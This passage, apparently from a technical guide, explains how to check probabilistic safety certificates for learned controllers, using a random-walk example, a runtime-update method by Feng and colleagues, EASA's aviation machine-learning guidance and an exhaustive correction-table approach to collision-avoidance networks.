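On a bounded region, an allowance can cover small errors in a polynomial's coefficients. A polynomial of degree 12 in six variables has 18,564 coefficients. If each is off by at most $10^{-8}$ and every variable lies between −1 and 1, the total error is at most 0.00019. Adding this to $\beta$ restores the condition on the expected rise. The bound on the failure probability then grows by about 0.002 over ten steps, but by 0.19 over a thousand. If the variables range up to 10, a monomial of degree 12 can reach $10^{12}$,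 and an error of $10^{-8}$ in its coefficient can change the polynomial by $10^4$. The allowance would then be too large to be useful, so the engineer should rescale the variables first.

No allowance of this kind works for a condition that must hold on an unbounded set. A solver with that tolerance cannot distinguish $x^2 - 10^{-8}x^4$ from $x^2$, but the first polynomial is negative when $|x| > 10{,}000$. The remedy is to round the entries of $Q$ to fractions, adjust them until the two expressions match exactly, and confirm in exact arithmetic that $Q$ still has no negative eigenvalues. This works if the solver's $Q$ was not too close to having a negative eigenvalue.

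A trained barrier needs a verifier that covers every state. Mathiesen and colleagues describe the options available in 2022. Exact methods based on logic solvers or integer programming could handle only networks with 20 to 30 neurons in each of two or three hidden layers. Checks that combine a grid with a Lipschitz constant worked for large networks but were usually very conservative. Mathiesen and colleagues chose bound propagation, which falls between the two. They also use its bounds during training, so an error in that code could corrupt both training and the final check. The certificate's recipient can rule this out by checking it with a second, separately written verifier.

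Checking sampled states can show that a trained barrier is invalid, if its expected increase at one of them is clearly more than $\beta$, but it cannot replace the verifier.

### Evidence for the constants

The proof may also depend on numbers that the engineer supplied, such as a noise level, a Lipschitz constant or the radius of an ambiguity set. The recipient should ask where each number came from and how the bound changes if it is somewhat wrong. For the random walk, the 0.975 certificate assumes steps with a standard deviation of 0.1. The certificate is still true at 0.11, but at 0.12 the walk from 0.25 fails in about 3 per cent of runs, so the certificate is false. A thousand recorded steps determine the standard deviation to within about 2 per cent, which is good evidence for this constant. The recording should cover complete runs so that the recipient can also check that successive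 steps are independent.

A Lipschitz constant is harder to support, because data can only show that it is too small. A derivation from the physics of the machine and the weights of the network is better evidence. If the engineer chose the constant because a larger one made the bound vacuous, the certificate has little value.

### When a certificate stops applying

Retraining a controller voids its certificate, and smaller changes can too. Engineers often round a network's weights to fit it on a cheaper chip, and the proof may apply only to the network before rounding. Suppose the rounding shifts the next state by at most 0.001, in a system with the same noise as the random walk. By the total variation argument from the section on long horizons, the safety probability can fall by at most about 0.04 over ten steps, so a bound of 0.975 becomes 0.935. Checking the old barrier against the new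 controller may lower the bound by less. For $x^2$, the shift raises $\beta$ by about 0.002, which lowers the bound by about 0.02.

When the starting states change, a barrier certificate needs only a new $\eta$. For example, if the walk may now start anywhere between −0.5 and 0.5, the barrier $x^2$ certifies 0.65 instead of 0.8375. An average guarantee, however, can become false even if the system stays the same. For the walk, the average claim of 0.99 becomes false if users always start at the ends of the interval. If no region of starting states becomes more than three times as likely as before, the average failure probability at most triples, so the recipient still has a weaker bound.

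If the disturbances change, every kind of certificate needs rechecking, unless its proof already allowed for the change. A monitor can detect some changes. For example, about 200 recorded steps are usually enough to detect a rise in the walk's standard deviation from 0.1 to 0.12.

A certificate based on counting runs is also void if the team retrained a failed controller until it passed on the same starting states and recorded disturbances, because that data is no longer held out. The recipient should ask how many controllers the team tested on it.

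### Updating the probability during a run

Even a valid certificate describes only the probability of safety calculated at the start of the run. A walk that starts at 0.25 has a 0.988 chance of staying safe for ten steps. If it is still safe but above 0.5 at step 5, its chance of staying safe through step 10 is only about 0.93.

In November 2025, Feng, An and Xu (2025) published a method for such updates in *Runtime Safety and Reach-avoid Prediction of Stochastic Systems via Observation-aware Barrier Functions*. An observation tells the monitor that the state lies in some set at some time. By the definition of conditional probability,

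$$\Pr(\text{safe} \mid \text{observations}) = 1 - \frac{\Pr(\text{failure and observations})}{\Pr(\text{observations})} \ge 1 - \frac{p}{q},$$

where $p$ is an upper bound on the numerator and $q$ a lower bound on the denominator. In the example, the walk has a 0.13 chance of being above 0.5 at step 5, and a 0.009 chance of being there and then failing. The ratio is 0.07.

Before the run, a solver finds a polynomial barrier whose expected value never rises, so the barrier bounds the risk over unlimited time. When an observation arrives, the method places this barrier just after the latest observation and works backward to the start of the run. Each step replaces the current function with its expected next value, and at each observation time the method also sets the function to zero outside the observed set. The highest value of the final function over the starting states is $p$. To get $q$,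 the method repeats the calculation with the constant 1 in place of the barrier and takes the lowest value over the starting states.

Feng and colleagues tested this on nine systems with up to three variables, some of which also had to reach a target. After five observations, the bound was higher than before the run for four systems and lower for five. It rose from 0.504 to 0.963 for a model of interacting populations and fell from 0.704 to 0.124 for a point drifting along a line. The initial barrier took up to 15 seconds to compute, and an update after five observations took 0.2 to 5.6 seconds, which is too slow for many control loops.

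A safety bound can be lower without the system being more dangerous, because dividing by $q$ magnifies any looseness in $p$. In the walk example, a barrier that overstated $p$ by 0.02 would lower the bound by 0.15. Feng and colleagues give no simulated probabilities that would distinguish looseness from greater danger, and they report no exact recheck of the solver's polynomials.

As printed, two of the examples also break the method's conditions. One system starts at least 1.2 units from the origin, outside the disc of radius 1 on which the barrier conditions hold. In the other example, the drifting point moves up to 0.4 units per step toward a target 0.2 wide, so it can jump over the target and never return. This violates the theorem for reaching a target, which assumes that the system eventually enters either the target or the unsafe set.

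The method also assumes independent noise with a known distribution. It uses observations to locate the state but not to update the noise distribution, so if a lasting gust caused three equal movements, the method would still model them as independent disturbances that happened to be equal.

### What aviation guidance asks for

*Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, a March 2024 concept paper from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), covers several of these checks for systems that assist people or work with them under human oversight. EASA says developers should keep test data separate from training data, and warns that further training may require a new test set. Developers should also show that converting a network for its final hardware has not harmed its properties, keep models and data under version control, and monitor whether inputs stay within the assumed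 range and distribution. EASA does not accept systems that continue learning in use.

One objective asks for "quantifiable generalisation bounds", which limit the gap between a network's error rate in development and its error rate in operation. The classical bound for $N$ training examples is

$$\text{gap} < \sqrt{\frac{d \ln(2N/d) + \ln(1/\delta)}{N}},$$

where $d$, the VC dimension, measures how complicated the functions are that the network can represent. With $d = 10{,}000$ and a million examples, the gap can be 0.23. Reducing it to 0.01 takes about 1.2 billion examples. EASA acknowledges that such bounds are often too large for neural networks unless developers have an unreasonable amount of data. It accepts that developers can instead get a bound from a large separate test set, which doesn't depend on the network's complexity. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 23,000 independent test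 examples are enough for a gap of 0.01 at 99 per cent confidence.

A bound on a network's error rate applies to single outputs, not whole runs. A network that errs on 0.1 per cent of inputs could make an error in up to 10 per cent of runs with 100 decisions, even if the inputs in flight have the same distribution as the test data. If its errors take the aircraft into states unlike those in the test data, the share could be higher.

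The 2024 guidance did not cover reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error method used to train many learned controllers. In June 2026, EASA (2026) released a proposed third issue of the guidance that adds reinforcement learning and systems that operate without a person present. EASA took comments on the proposal until 12 August.

### Checking every input

*On the Applicability of Safety Nets* by Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) replaces the statistical bound with an exhaustive check. Their networks approximate the advice tables of two simplified collision avoidance systems, one for turns and one for climbs and descents. They run each network on every grid point of its table and use a smaller correction table to store the points where the network's advice is wrong. The deployed system rounds its state to the nearest grid point and checks the correction table before using the network,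 so it agrees with the original table at every grid point.

| | Turns | Climbs and descents |
|---|---|---|
| Grid points | 2.2 million | 36.5 million |
| Correct without the correction table | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Size of networks and correction table | 4.8 MiB | 223 MiB |

Christensen and colleagues argue that this meets EASA's objective with a gap of exactly zero. They compare the sizes with the 4 GiB needed for a table for the full collision avoidance system, but the simplified systems cover far fewer states than a full-scale system, which could have over a billion in each part. For the simplified systems, a plain table with one byte of advice per grid point would take only about 2 MiB for turns and 35 MiB for climbs and descents, and there would be no network to verify. They estimate that better encoding would shrink the climb and descent system to about 20 MiB, so the network may still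 save space there.

Because the gap is zero, whatever the engineer has proved about the table, with states rounded to grid points, also holds for the network, but the zero gap does not itself show that the advice is safe. Rounding helps with the proof about the table because the controller then takes one known action in each box around a grid point.

### What a certificate has to state

*EASA's Approach to Artificial Intelligence in Aviation* (EASA, 2026) suggests that authorities ask applicants about a system's intended function, operating limits, data sources, validation evidence and monitoring before discussing how to approve it. A safety probability needs more detail, because each check above depends on information that the certificate must supply. The table lists this information for the fine-grid certificate of the random walk.

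| Item | Entry for the random walk |
|---|---|
| Closed loop | The next position is the present one plus a random step. A learned controller would need its exact version, software and hardware. |
| State | Position only |
| Safe set and horizon | Between −1 and 1 at steps 0 to 10, not between steps |
| Starting states | Every start from −0.25 to 0.25, as a worst case |
| Bound and confidence | At least 0.975, with no confidence level because the proof uses no data |
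| Disturbances | Independent Gaussian steps with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1, with evidence for each part |
| Other constants | None. A data-driven proof would list its Lipschitz constants or radius and their sources. |
| Proof | The 100 cells, their probability intervals, the code and an allowance for rounding |
| Test runs | None. A certificate based on runs would give their number, how the engineer drew them and how many controllers the team tried. |
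| Limits of use | Recheck if the standard deviation exceeds 0.11 or successive steps are correlated |

The word "independent" is essential in the row on disturbances because, without it, the entry would also describe the lasting gust, for which the bound is false.
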